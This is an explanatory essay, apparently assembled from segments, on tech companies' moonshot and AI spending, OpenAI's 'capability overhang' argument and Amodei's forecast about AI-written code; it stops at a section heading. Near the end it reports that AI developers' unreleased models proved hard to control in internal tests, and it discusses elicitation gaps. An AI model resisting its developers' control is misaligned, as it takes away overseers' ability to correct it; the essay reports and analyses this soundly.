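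Calico, founded in 2013 to study ageing, has published a lot of biology research but has not brought a drug to market. Drugs take a long time to develop, so a supporter could reasonably ask for another decade, though supporters of a company that was never going to succeed could make the same argument.

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to news reports. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and two of its scientists won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for their work on predicting the shapes of proteins. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group in 2023, and the combined team makes the Gemini models. Alphabet's finance chief has described the company's AI research as a foundation for all its businesses, from search to Waymo's driverless cars. DeepMind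 may have been the best purchase of all, although Alphabet does not report how much of its profit depends on DeepMind's work, and nobody knows what Google's own researchers would have achieved without it.

### Did Waymo pay for the rest?

Alphabet reports most of its long-range ventures in one segment, called Other Bets. In the annual reports for 2015 to 2022, as first published, the segment's operating losses add up to $34.5 billion. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* gives losses of $4.1 billion for 2023, $4.4 billion for 2024 and $7.5 billion for 2025. The total for the eleven years is about $51 billion.

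The total doesn't cover the same businesses in every year, because Alphabet moved Nest, which makes thermostats, out of the segment in 2018 and DeepMind in 2023. It therefore includes several years of DeepMind's costs but little of what Google later gained from it.

Thiel said in 2012 that Google had cash it had no idea how to invest. Alphabet has now lost about that much on Other Bets, so it did find ambitious projects to fund. Whether it spent the money well depends largely on Waymo.

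Google started its driverless car project in 2009, made it a separate company, Waymo, in 2016 and opened a service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026 and had reached 15 American cities by October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). By 18 November it was giving more than half a million a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The same article reports an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which Waymo's cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo did the analysis itself, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference over that many miles.

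California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one without a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026). These problems limit where the cars can go, but Waymo provides half a million rides a week and has passed the stage at which Loon and Glass failed.

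Waymo looks like a good investment on paper. Investors valued it at $126 billion in February 2026, about two and a half times the whole segment's losses. A fairer comparison is with what Alphabet could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. At a return of 10 percent a year, the money it lost would have grown to about $80 billion by the end of 2025. Waymo's valuation is still higher, but outside investors own part of the company.

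But the valuation is mostly a forecast. Other Bets, of which Waymo is only a part, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.5 billion a year, and lost $2.05 billion in the same three months. Investors who pay 85 times annual revenue for a business that loses money are betting on future rides. Page was right that driverless cars would stop seeming crazy, but it's too early to say that they have covered the cost of the balloons.

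### Meta's metaverse

Unlike Google, which spread its risk, Meta made one very big bet. In October 2021 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Facebook after the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets and glasses. He wrote in a public letter that he hoped the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Horizon Worlds, Meta's main virtual world, had fewer than 200,000 monthly users.

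Zuckerberg's decade runs until 2031, so his forecast has not strictly failed, but Meta is no longer spending as if it expects the forecast to come true. Reality Labs, the division that makes the headsets, glasses and virtual worlds, had operating losses of $10.2 billion in 2021, $13.7 billion in 2022, $16.1 billion in 2023 and $17.7 billion in 2024, according to Meta's annual reports. It lost another $19.2 billion in 2025, according to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*, which brings the five-year total to about $77 billion. Fortune (2026) puts the total at roughly $80 billion, counting from late 2020, when Meta began to report the division separately.

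Meta cut about a tenth of Reality Labs' staff in January 2026 and closed three virtual reality studios. In October it said it would move money from the division to AI (Gerut, 2026, *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It still expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027 (杨, 2026, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a Chinese report on the results). By the end of 2026, the division's losses since the start of 2021 should total about $95 billion, nearly twice what Alphabet lost on Other Bets in eleven years.

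Some of that money may turn out to be useful. Reality Labs also makes Meta's smart glasses, and Zuckerberg wants Muse, the company's AI model, at the centre of them. He told analysts in October that the division's results were "trending towards profitability", as The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports. If the glasses succeed, Meta will be able to say that the programme paid off, although with a product that few people associated with the word "metaverse". This would illustrate Page's point about learning from failure, but the programme cost more than a hundred times as much as DeepMind.

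The metaverse also made some investors more suspicious of the next big idea. In Meta's results for the third quarter of 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the next few years would be the most exciting in the company's history if it delivered "even a fraction of the opportunity ahead". Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* said investors were again doubting how Meta spends its money, after what it called the "scarring Reality Labs misallocation of capital". Its analyst was less pessimistic because AI was already improving Meta's advertising. The metaverse had no such effect on the existing business.

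### The AI build-out

Spending on AI is far larger than spending on moonshots. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as buildings and computers, was $51.4 billion, about as much as Other Bets lost in eleven years. The comparison slightly understates the relative cost of the moonshots, because Alphabet can use a data centre for years or rent it out but can't recover an operating loss that way.

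*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares what the four largest spenders planned for 2026 at the start of the year with what they planned in October.

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

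Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, could add up to $88 billion and bring the total to $828 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. All of the five companies except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than they took in from their operations. Gerut cites an analyst at S&P Global who expects the industry's spending to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $1.08 trillion of spending commitments in Alphabet's latest quarterly filing, some of them running past 2031.

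OpenAI mostly rents its computing power, so its plans appear in contracts with suppliers, but it has no public filing that lists them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tracker's count of signed deals, puts OpenAI's at $730.4 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives a similar figure, $750 billion. Both figures are more than fifty times OpenAI's reported 2025 revenue, though the payments are spread over many years and the revenue is growing.

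OpenAI keeps signing new deals. It leased a 10-gigawatt campus in August, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026), and took another 457 megawatts for six years in November, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026).

All these figures are less firm than they appear. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including any "up to" amounts, and most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. In November 2025, Sam Altman spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but AIStockWire finds signed contracts for only about half of that.

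### How leaders justify the sums

The leaders mostly defend the spending by arguing that spending too little would be a worse mistake than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence would be worse. That November, Altman argued that a shortage of computing power was a greater and more likely danger for OpenAI than a surplus.

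This is like the moonshot argument, except that the company is trying to avoid a large loss instead of win a large prize. If building too much would waste $100 billion and building too little would cost a company $1 trillion in lost business, building is the better choice whenever the chance of needing the capacity is above about 9 percent. If falling behind would cost only $300 billion, the chance has to be above 25 percent. The conclusion depends heavily on the estimated cost of falling behind, which leaders rarely give, and a chief executive who fears being left behind is likely to guess high.

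They can also point to customers, while Loon and Horizon Worlds had few. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) attributes a 103 percent rise in Google's cloud revenue to strong demand for AI from businesses. The cloud division's operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion that quarter.

Some of this demand comes from companies making the same bet. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for it partly with money from investors. 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes that the return on the build-out depends partly on whether OpenAI and Anthropic can keep raising enough money to honour their contracts. Cloud revenue is therefore good evidence of demand for computing power today, but weaker evidence that the final customers will pay for it in 2030.

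### Who can say no to a founder?

A leader who wants to spend ten years on something unprofitable has to keep shareholders from stopping it. In the same 2004 letter that described the 10 percent bets, Google's founders told investors that they would have little say over strategy, because the founders were keeping shares with ten votes each. Those shares have long given Page and Brin a combined majority of the votes, so no outside shareholder could have forced Alphabet to close Other Bets.

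Zuckerberg has the same kind of power. He owns 13 percent of Meta but controls 61 percent of its votes (Gioino, 2026). In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital held Meta shares, asked Zuckerberg in an open letter to limit metaverse spending to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg cut thousands of jobs, but Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion the following year. At most companies, a chief executive in that position would have had to give up the project or the job.

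In October 2026 Meta announced a new class of nonvoting shares. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the company can use them to raise capital, pay employees and buy other companies without diluting anyone's voting power. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which had 56.1 percent of the votes, approved the plan in writing, so Meta didn't need a shareholder vote. *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI* (Hoffman, 2026) describes the shares as a way for Zuckerberg to pay for AI while keeping control.

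AI is probably not the only reason for Meta's plan to issue non-voting shares. Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*, found in the filing that Meta could have sold about $700 billion of ordinary shares before Zuckerberg lost his voting majority. That would cover roughly five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate without using any of Meta's earnings. Zuckerberg was also facing a proposed California tax on billionaires' wealth, and the new shares would let him raise the money to pay it without selling any votes. Some shareholders have sued to block the plan, alleging in their complaint that "Zuckerberg has always been fixated with his control" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*).

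Anthropic filed to go public the same month, with a more elaborate arrangement. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) describes a trust that elects most of the board and whose trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain for 90 days. Such a structure protects a leader who wants to spend against shareholders' wishes, but it would equally protect one who wanted to slow down, which both Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders have said the industry may need to do.

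A vote can't undo a contract, however, and AIStockWire classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's computing deals as non-cancelable. That total includes minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic can leave those three deals if the supplier seriously breaches the terms and fails to fix the breach, but not because it has changed its mind about how far AI will advance.

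Founder control explains the moonshots better than it explains the AI build-out. No shareholder has a majority of the votes at Amazon or Microsoft, yet Amazon plans to spend more in 2026 than any of the others. Outside shareholders have complained about AI spending and sometimes sold their shares, but so far have not stopped it at any company.

### Did the belief cause the spending?

Page's one percent remark can't have prompted most of Google's moonshots. The car project was four years old when he spoke at I/O, and Glass was already on sale to developers. He may well have believed the same thing in 2009, but in that case the speech described a decision he had made years earlier.

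Belief is still the best explanation for the moonshots. In 2009, Google had no serious competitor in driverless cars, no customers for them and no prospect of revenue for years. Zuckerberg kept paying for the metaverse when investors wanted him to stop and few rivals were following. Neither decision had an obvious short-term commercial reason, but Zuckerberg had often complained that Apple and Google controlled the phones on which people used his apps, and his longer-term commercial aim was for Meta to own the next device.

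Spending on AI has several ordinary explanations. Customers are paying for AI, rivals are building it, and a company that stops may lose its best researchers to one that continues. Public enthusiasm also doesn't reliably predict who spends most. Pérez-Urbina ranked technology leaders by how much they had written about AI, and nobody from Amazon was among his top seven. Amazon's budget suggests that a company can spend heavily without the rhetoric, though its leaders may believe much progress is still to come without publishing essays about it.

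Competition is also hard to separate from belief in further progress. If Pichai and Zuckerberg thought that AI models were close to their limit, neither would have much reason to fear that the other would pull ahead. Plausibly, a shared belief in large gains to come started the competition, and demand and fear of rivals now determine how much each company spends.

Claims about future progress probably matter more to OpenAI than to Microsoft. Microsoft can pay for a data centre out of its profits, but OpenAI has to persuade investors to cover contracts far larger than its revenue, and it does this partly by giving a convincing account of what lies ahead. Page used his speeches similarly, on a smaller scale, to persuade engineers to join projects that frightened them.

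The best evidence would be internal documents, such as the papers a board sees before it approves a data centre. If three years of expected cloud sales are enough to justify the spending, it doesn't depend on a belief in a transformed future. That belief is essential if the spending pays off only when AI does most of the economy's work by 2035. Companies rarely publish such papers, though they sometimes become public through lawsuits.

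Outsiders can use contract terms as a rougher test of whether leaders believe their own forecasts. A leader who doubted them would try to keep the right to cancel, so Anthropic's non-cancelable deals suggest confidence. But suppliers who must build the data centres may have refused to offer any other terms.

A downturn would reveal more about why companies are spending. If demand for AI fell, a company responding to its customers would cut its budget within a few quarters, and one copying its rivals would cut when they did. Only a company acting on a long-range belief would keep building alone, as Meta did with the metaverse in 2023. AI has not yet had such a downturn. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald reports that late deliveries from suppliers were the reason.

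## Why do AI companies say that users lag behind the models?

Since late 2025, executives at OpenAI and Microsoft have argued that AI models can already do far more than people ask of them. OpenAI calls this gap the capability overhang. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI should be able to check whether the gap exists and how large it is. It tried in January 2026, but it mostly measured differences among its customers.

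### From hardware to users

People worried about safety brought the term "overhang" into discussions of AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the original idea: if enough computers to run many powerful AI systems exist before anyone has written the software, many such systems will soon follow the first. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* covers a related case, in which a new algorithm gets far more out of existing computers. In both cases, the worry was a sudden jump that nobody had prepared for.

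Some people concluded that AI developers should hurry, because if the best models always needed most of the world's computing power, no backlog of hardware could build up and change would come gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think racing would be suicidal while researchers are so far from knowing how to make AI pursue the goals people intend.

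In March 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that GPT-4 had a "capability overhang" because neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the full extent of what it could do. He said people would discover more of its abilities over the following years, including ways to do harm (reposted on Willison's blog, 2023).

OpenAI later kept using the phrase but expressed much less worry. Its *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) called the gap between what AI can do and how most people use it "immense", but did not yet call it an overhang. On 29 December, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, used a similar term in *Looking Ahead to 2026*, the first post on his new blog. He described a "model overhang", in which AI's capability outpaces people's ability to have a real-world impact with it.

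The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability* took Nadella to mean that people had not yet learned to use AI. But most of the remedies he listed were work for the people who build AI, such as better product design and software that compensates for the models' weaknesses. He had reason to focus on the products. PPC Land reports that, days earlier, he had told managers that Microsoft's own AI assistant, Copilot, "doesn't really work" when connected to email.

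Fidji Simo, then in charge of OpenAI's products, soon made a similar argument in *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*. She promised to address the overhang "through exceptional products", chiefly by turning ChatGPT from a chatbot into an assistant that remembers a user's goals and acts on them. The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative* reported that the two companies were now making the same argument. On 18 January 2026, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, made "practical adoption" the company's focus for the year. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, she explained that adoption brings in revenue, which pays for more computing power.

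### Which gap?

OpenAI gave the term "capability overhang" at least three meanings within a few days. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026), its main report on the subject, defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), by George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, describes it as the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and "everybody else".

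These gaps can change independently. If a firm's analysts start using every feature of ChatGPT to write reports that nobody reads, the gap in use closes but the gap in value stays the same. If everyone in a country uses AI equally badly, there is no gap of Osborne's kind, however much the models could do for them.

### How OpenAI measured it

The report's main measure is reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while working towards an answer. Harder questions usually require more of them, so OpenAI treats the number as a sign of how deeply someone uses AI. OpenAI compared only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the $20-a-month plan, because they all have the same access to reasoning models and tools.

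Among those subscribers, a "power user" at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. This suggests that power users also sent roughly two and a half times as many messages, though percentiles do not multiply exactly. Much of the sevenfold gap therefore comes from using ChatGPT more often, which need not mean using it for anything harder.

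OpenAI's own staff were further ahead, with the average employee using 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the typical Plus subscriber and more than five times as many per message. If "average" means the mean, the figure may overstate a typical employee's use, because a few very heavy users can pull a mean well above the median. OpenAI thinks 15 is too low because it leaves out Codex, the coding tool that its engineers and researchers mostly use. The figure could have both problems. Either way, AI developers' own use is a poor guide to how much AI people in other jobs, such as dentists, need.

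In *There's a 'mismatch' between AI's abilities and the value companies are capturing*, Estrada (2026) reports that Friar described the result after that month's World Economic Forum in Davos by saying that frontier users use "seven times the amount of intelligence" of the average user. The report had already renamed reasoning tokens, which are units of text, "thinking capabilities". Friar then described the same count as an amount of intelligence, without new data.

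The gap between countries was smaller than the gap between people. Across more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens per person as subscribers in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. Osborne took this to show that income alone does not explain the gap. A simpler explanation is that $20 a month is a lot of money in Pakistan, so only people with a serious use for ChatGPT pay it, while in the Netherlands many casual users do. This bias, which OpenAI acknowledges in its note on methods, could account for much of the ranking.

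The differences were larger for some kinds of work. Users in Singapore, the leader in coding, sent more than three times as many coding messages as those in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries were only 46 percent ahead. Per person, leading countries used the more advanced tools, such as data analysis and agents that carry out multi-step tasks, two to four times as much as the typical country.

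The report also covers workers whose employers pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. Among those who used it at least monthly, 19 percent had never tried data analysis, 14 percent had never tried reasoning and 12 percent had never tried search. These numbers come from OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025), which also gives the shares for daily users as 3, 1 and 1 percent. OpenAI left the daily figures out of the January report. They suggest that nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT regularly has tried the main tools, and that most of the people who haven't seldom use it.

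### Users are not a ceiling

Comparing users with each other can't show how much of the model's capability any of them uses. Suppose a model can do 100 kinds of useful task. The median user uses it for two and the power user for 14, a sevenfold gap. A year later, a better model can do 200, but nobody has changed their habits. The gap between users is still sevenfold, although the median user now uses 1 percent of what is possible instead of 2 percent. If the power users then dropped to two tasks as well, the overhang measured this way would vanish, even though everyone would be using only 1 percent of what the model can do.

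More tokens need not mean more value either. A tenant who pastes in the lease and names the disputed clause might get a good letter to the landlord for 2,000 reasoning tokens. Another who asks a vague question and tries again several times might end up with a worse letter for 14,000. By OpenAI's measure, the second tenant would be the power user. Progress in the models also distorts this measure. Friar wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* (September 2026) that better models can finish a task with fewer attempts, which would show up as shallower use.

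OpenAI concedes a fair amount of this. It calls the comparison between users "an imperfect proxy" that does not accurately measure the limit of what the models can do, and it says reasoning tokens are only one sign of depth. It also argues that its estimates are conservative, because they mostly exclude the people on its most expensive plan and the companies that build its models into their own software. Including them would probably widen the gap between users, but it would not make the models' limit any easier to measure.

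OpenAI also describes the overhang as "widening", but its ratios come from a single period, so they cannot show a trend. The enterprise report does include a trend: among organisations that build on OpenAI's models, the average number of reasoning tokens rose about 320-fold in a year, while the best models' time horizons were growing only about 3.3-fold a year. If tokens measured how much of AI's capability people use, the overhang would have been shrinking rapidly. More likely, tokens are a poor measure of this, and many of these organisations had barely used reasoning models a year earlier.

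A better test would give typical users and experts the same tasks and the same model, then have judges compare the results without knowing who produced them. OpenAI already has suitable tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work. Even the experts' results might understate what the model can do, because a model can have abilities that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. Safety researchers call this an elicitation gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now draws out much of what models can do, but thinks messy tasks, with results that are hard to check, may be an exception.

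### Is the problem the user, the product or the employer?

Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blames the way people use AI. He thinks workers give it tasks that are too small, treating it as a search engine, or too big, asking it to solve billion-dollar problems. If he is right, training should help. In OpenAI's survey of 9,000 workers, those who used ChatGPT for about seven kinds of task reported saving five times as much time as those who used it for about four. But the difference may partly reflect their jobs. An analyst with many suitable tasks will both use AI for more things and save more time, while a receptionist trained to use it for seven kinds of task might still save very little.

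People seem to learn from practice. Friar reported in September that people on individual plans sent about 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and had tried about twice as many kinds of task. If the study followed only people who were still using ChatGPT after six months, the rise overstates how much users learn, because those who found it useless had left.

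The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the product is at fault. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he calls talk of a capability gap "a way to avoid saying that you don't have clear product-market fit", meaning that the product does not meet a strong need for most of the people who try it. Eighty percent of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, which is under three a day, and only 5 percent paid. Some of those users joined partway through the year, so the message figure slightly understates how much people used ChatGPT. Evans doubts that a better model would help someone who opens ChatGPT, sees an empty box and can't think of anything to ask.

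The writer Jasmine Sun offers one explanation for why users lag behind the models. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, she argues that most people's problems are "not software-shaped" and that most people would not notice the ones that are. A programmer who does something three times thinks of automating it, while other people keep doing it by hand. This partly supports Chatterji's view, because people can learn to notice such problems. But it also suggests that some of the models' unused capability would not help the people who are not using it.

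heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications*, an article on a German technology news site, complains that OpenAI never considers whether AI might not yet be ready for every kind of work. It adds that the 19 percent who had never tried data analysis may simply have no data to analyse. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he called slow adoption a "cope" for abilities that the models lacked. His argument, which he borrows from the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that a skilled immigrant fits into a new country's economy quickly, so an AI that was truly as capable as a skilled worker should too. The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because employers have centuries of practice at hiring people and the law tells them who is responsible when an employee makes a mistake.

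A company may also be slow to change even when the tool works and its staff know how to use it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) predicts that AI will improve quickly but that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In its example, AI might find new drugs quickly, but the drugs would still spend years in clinical trials. After Davos, Friar similarly called adoption "a change-management challenge". History gives this view some support, since factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings around them, which took decades.

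Programming helps to separate these explanations. Sam Altman told a business audience in May 2026 that companies' adoption of AI coding tools was among the fastest he had ever seen for a new technology, according to Commonwealth Bank's *‘We try to think out loud’* (2026). He sells such tools, but few people dispute that programmers took to them quickly. Many of these programmers work for the same slow companies, under the same managers and security rules, as colleagues who hardly use AI, so slow organisations can't fully explain the lag.

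Code is probably different because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents do open-ended research and write it up, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. A manager who can't easily tell whether an AI's market analysis is right would have to redo the work or risk relying on it, and may sensibly decide not to use the AI at all. This favours heise's explanation for a lot of office work, though models have been improving fast and a failed test from mid-2026 may already be out of date.

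People also leave some of AI's abilities unused by choice. Altman told the same audience that he had tried letting AI handle his emails and Slack messages, which take up a huge amount of his time, but could not imagine handing them over any time soon. "We really do care about our interactions with people," he said. Choices like this add to the capability overhang as OpenAI defines it, but it is hard to see them as a problem that anyone should fix.

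### Does deeper use raise productivity?

If deeper use is as valuable as OpenAI believes, it should eventually show up in how much people produce. OpenAI's evidence is mostly workers' own reports. ChatGPT Enterprise users said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes on each day they used it, and three-quarters of the workers surveyed said it had improved the speed or quality of their work. People are not very good at estimating how long a task would have taken without help, and few will tell their employer that an expensive tool is useless. heise's writer correctly objects that none of OpenAI's figures shows that heavier use causes higher productivity.

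National productivity figures are a weak check on how much time workers say they save, because large savings for a few people can have little effect on an average. Fifty minutes is about a tenth of an eight-hour day. OpenAI had 7 million workplace accounts in late 2025. Even if every one had belonged to an American, they would have covered about 4 percent of the country's workers, and saving a tenth of those workers' time would have raised national output per hour by less than half a percent. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for other reasons. The true effect of AI could be larger, because many more people use it at work than OpenAI's customers alone.

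Osborne went further and claimed that differences in use between countries "already translate into real productivity gains". He gave no evidence that Pakistan or Vietnam had become more productive because a small number of subscribers there used more reasoning tokens.

Models improved a great deal during 2026. If missing abilities were the only thing holding companies back, as Patel argued at the end of 2025, productivity growth should have begun to pick up, and it has not. This is mild evidence that organisations are slow to adapt, or that models still lack abilities needed for the kinds of work most people do. A cleaner test of Chatterji's explanation would be for a large employer to train a randomly chosen half of its staff and compare their output with that of the other half.

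Altman told the Commonwealth Bank audience that business leaders were right to ask whether AI was producing measurable productivity gains, but that companies needed a little longer to work out how to run more efficiently. He said he would be more concerned if people were still asking that in a year's time (May 2027).

### Selling the remedy to governments

OpenAI published its report at Davos alongside an expansion of OpenAI for Countries, the programme that Osborne runs. The programme started in 2025 and had agreements with 11 countries by January 2026. The expansion added offers in education, health, worker training, cybersecurity, disaster preparedness and support for start-ups. The report described both a gap between leading and lagging countries and what governments could buy from OpenAI to close it.

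Some of the offers fit the diagnosis, since they could plausibly get people to use AI more. In Estonia, OpenAI put a version of ChatGPT for education into every secondary school, and more than 60 percent of teachers use it each week to plan lessons. In Australia, it is working with large employers to train more than 1.5 million workers. But OpenAI reports how many people use the tools, not whether Estonian pupils are learning more, so the results so far are mostly about the gap in use rather than the gap in value.

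Other parts of the programme are harder to connect with the overhang. At least six of the 11 agreements involve new computing capacity, including an A$7 billion campus in Sydney. More data centres would not obviously help if the problem is that people aren't using the AI they already have. OpenAI would answer that deep use takes a lot of computing. It equates seven times the "thinking power" with seven times the computing power, so a country of power users would need far more computing power.

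heise's writer suspects that the report is partly advertising, and that OpenAI would like governments to depend on it so heavily that they could not let it fail. The commercial motive is real but less direct than it looks. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month and starts asking harder questions costs OpenAI more and pays it nothing extra. OpenAI gains only if heavier users stay longer, move to a dearer plan or persuade their employers to sign up, and Friar's September post describes a business built on exactly that. A company can have a motive to say something true, in any case. The motive is a reason to want better evidence than a ratio between two groups of its own customers.

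Simo's departure from OpenAI in July 2026 left the company's focus in flux, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. But OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still describes turning capability into tools that people can use as a bigger task than producing the capability.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Training users and improving product design cannot give people access to a model that its developer has not released. In September 2026, Friar noted OpenAI's recent announcement that one of its internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. Even a mathematician who had mastered every feature of ChatGPT could not have used that model.

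This second gap seems to be growing, for reasons unrelated to users. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to control them in internal tests. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop.

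These accounts come from unnamed insiders, and a rumour that a product is too powerful to sell can be good publicity. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the accounts when responding to Axios. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

The two gaps call for nearly opposite responses. OpenAI wants to close the gap between users and public models by giving more people access and encouraging them to do more. The worried employees fear the same approach to the withheld models. Those models are closer to what Clark meant in 2023, abilities whose extent and dangers nobody fully knows, and to the older idea of a backlog that might arrive all at once.

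Staff at both companies are also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would give the people who build AI a growing advantage over everyone else. By August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was already getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour, according to Friar. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, since a model that its developers cannot control would already be running on their computers.

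## Was the prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code correct?

In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. He was wrong about programmers in general, who estimate that they still write about half of their code themselves, but roughly right about Anthropic's own code, though several months late. People have called the prediction everything from "wildly off the mark" to "absolutely true", mainly because they disagree about whose code he meant and how to count it.

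### What Amodei said

Amodei was speaking on 10 March at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, which published the transcript as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The council's president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would help people do more or leave everyone on the sofa living off a basic income. Amodei took programming as his example. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it.

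He immediately added that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do, make the main design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. As long as people had to do those tasks, he said, AI would make them more productive. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

Amodei was firmer about the first half of the forecast than the second. He said "I think" about the 90 percent and only "may" about the rest, so the second half could hardly turn out false. The press soon dropped this distinction. Three days later, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) reported that he had predicted AI would write 90 percent of "all the code produced", and a photo caption above that text said AI would write all code within a year.

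### Whose code?

Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Froman had asked about jobs across the economy, and "the code" without a qualifier most naturally means code in general. The best argument that he meant only Anthropic's code is that he introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which could refer to the company's own experience. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude's share of the company's code was in the low single digits until February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Unless that figure misses a lot of code that engineers pasted in from a chatbot, Anthropic was far below 90 percent when he spoke.

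The percentage also depends on which lines are counted. Engineers merge code when they add it to the shared collection from which a company builds its products. They also write a lot of code that they never merge, such as a script used once to draw a chart. AI writes a larger share of this throwaway code, so including it raises the percentage.

### The first deadline

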